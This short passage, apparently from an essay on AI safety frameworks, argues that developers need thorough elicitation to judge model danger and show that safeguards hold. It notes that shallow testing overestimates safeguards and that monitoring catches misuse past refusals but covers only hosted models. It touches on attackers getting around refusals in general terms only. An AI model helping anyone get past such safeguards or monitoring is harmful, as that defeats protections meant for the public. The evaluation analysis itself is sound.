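Developers who assume that a model is dangerous don't have to prove that it isn't, but they still need good elicitation. They have to know how dangerous the model is to decide how strong its safeguards must be and to tell whether it is approaching the next threshold. They also have to show that the safeguards work. OpenAI's framework allows, for example, the argument that malicious users can't do severe harm because they can't get the necessary ability out of the protected model. This is another claim about what can't be done, and a tester who tries only a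 few ways around the safeguards will overestimate how well they work.

Monitoring depends less on such a claim, because the developer can catch misuse even if an attacker gets past the model's refusals. But monitoring still has to work quickly enough, and it protects only hosted models. A developer that wants to publish the weights therefore still has to answer the harder question of what anyone who downloads the model could do with it.
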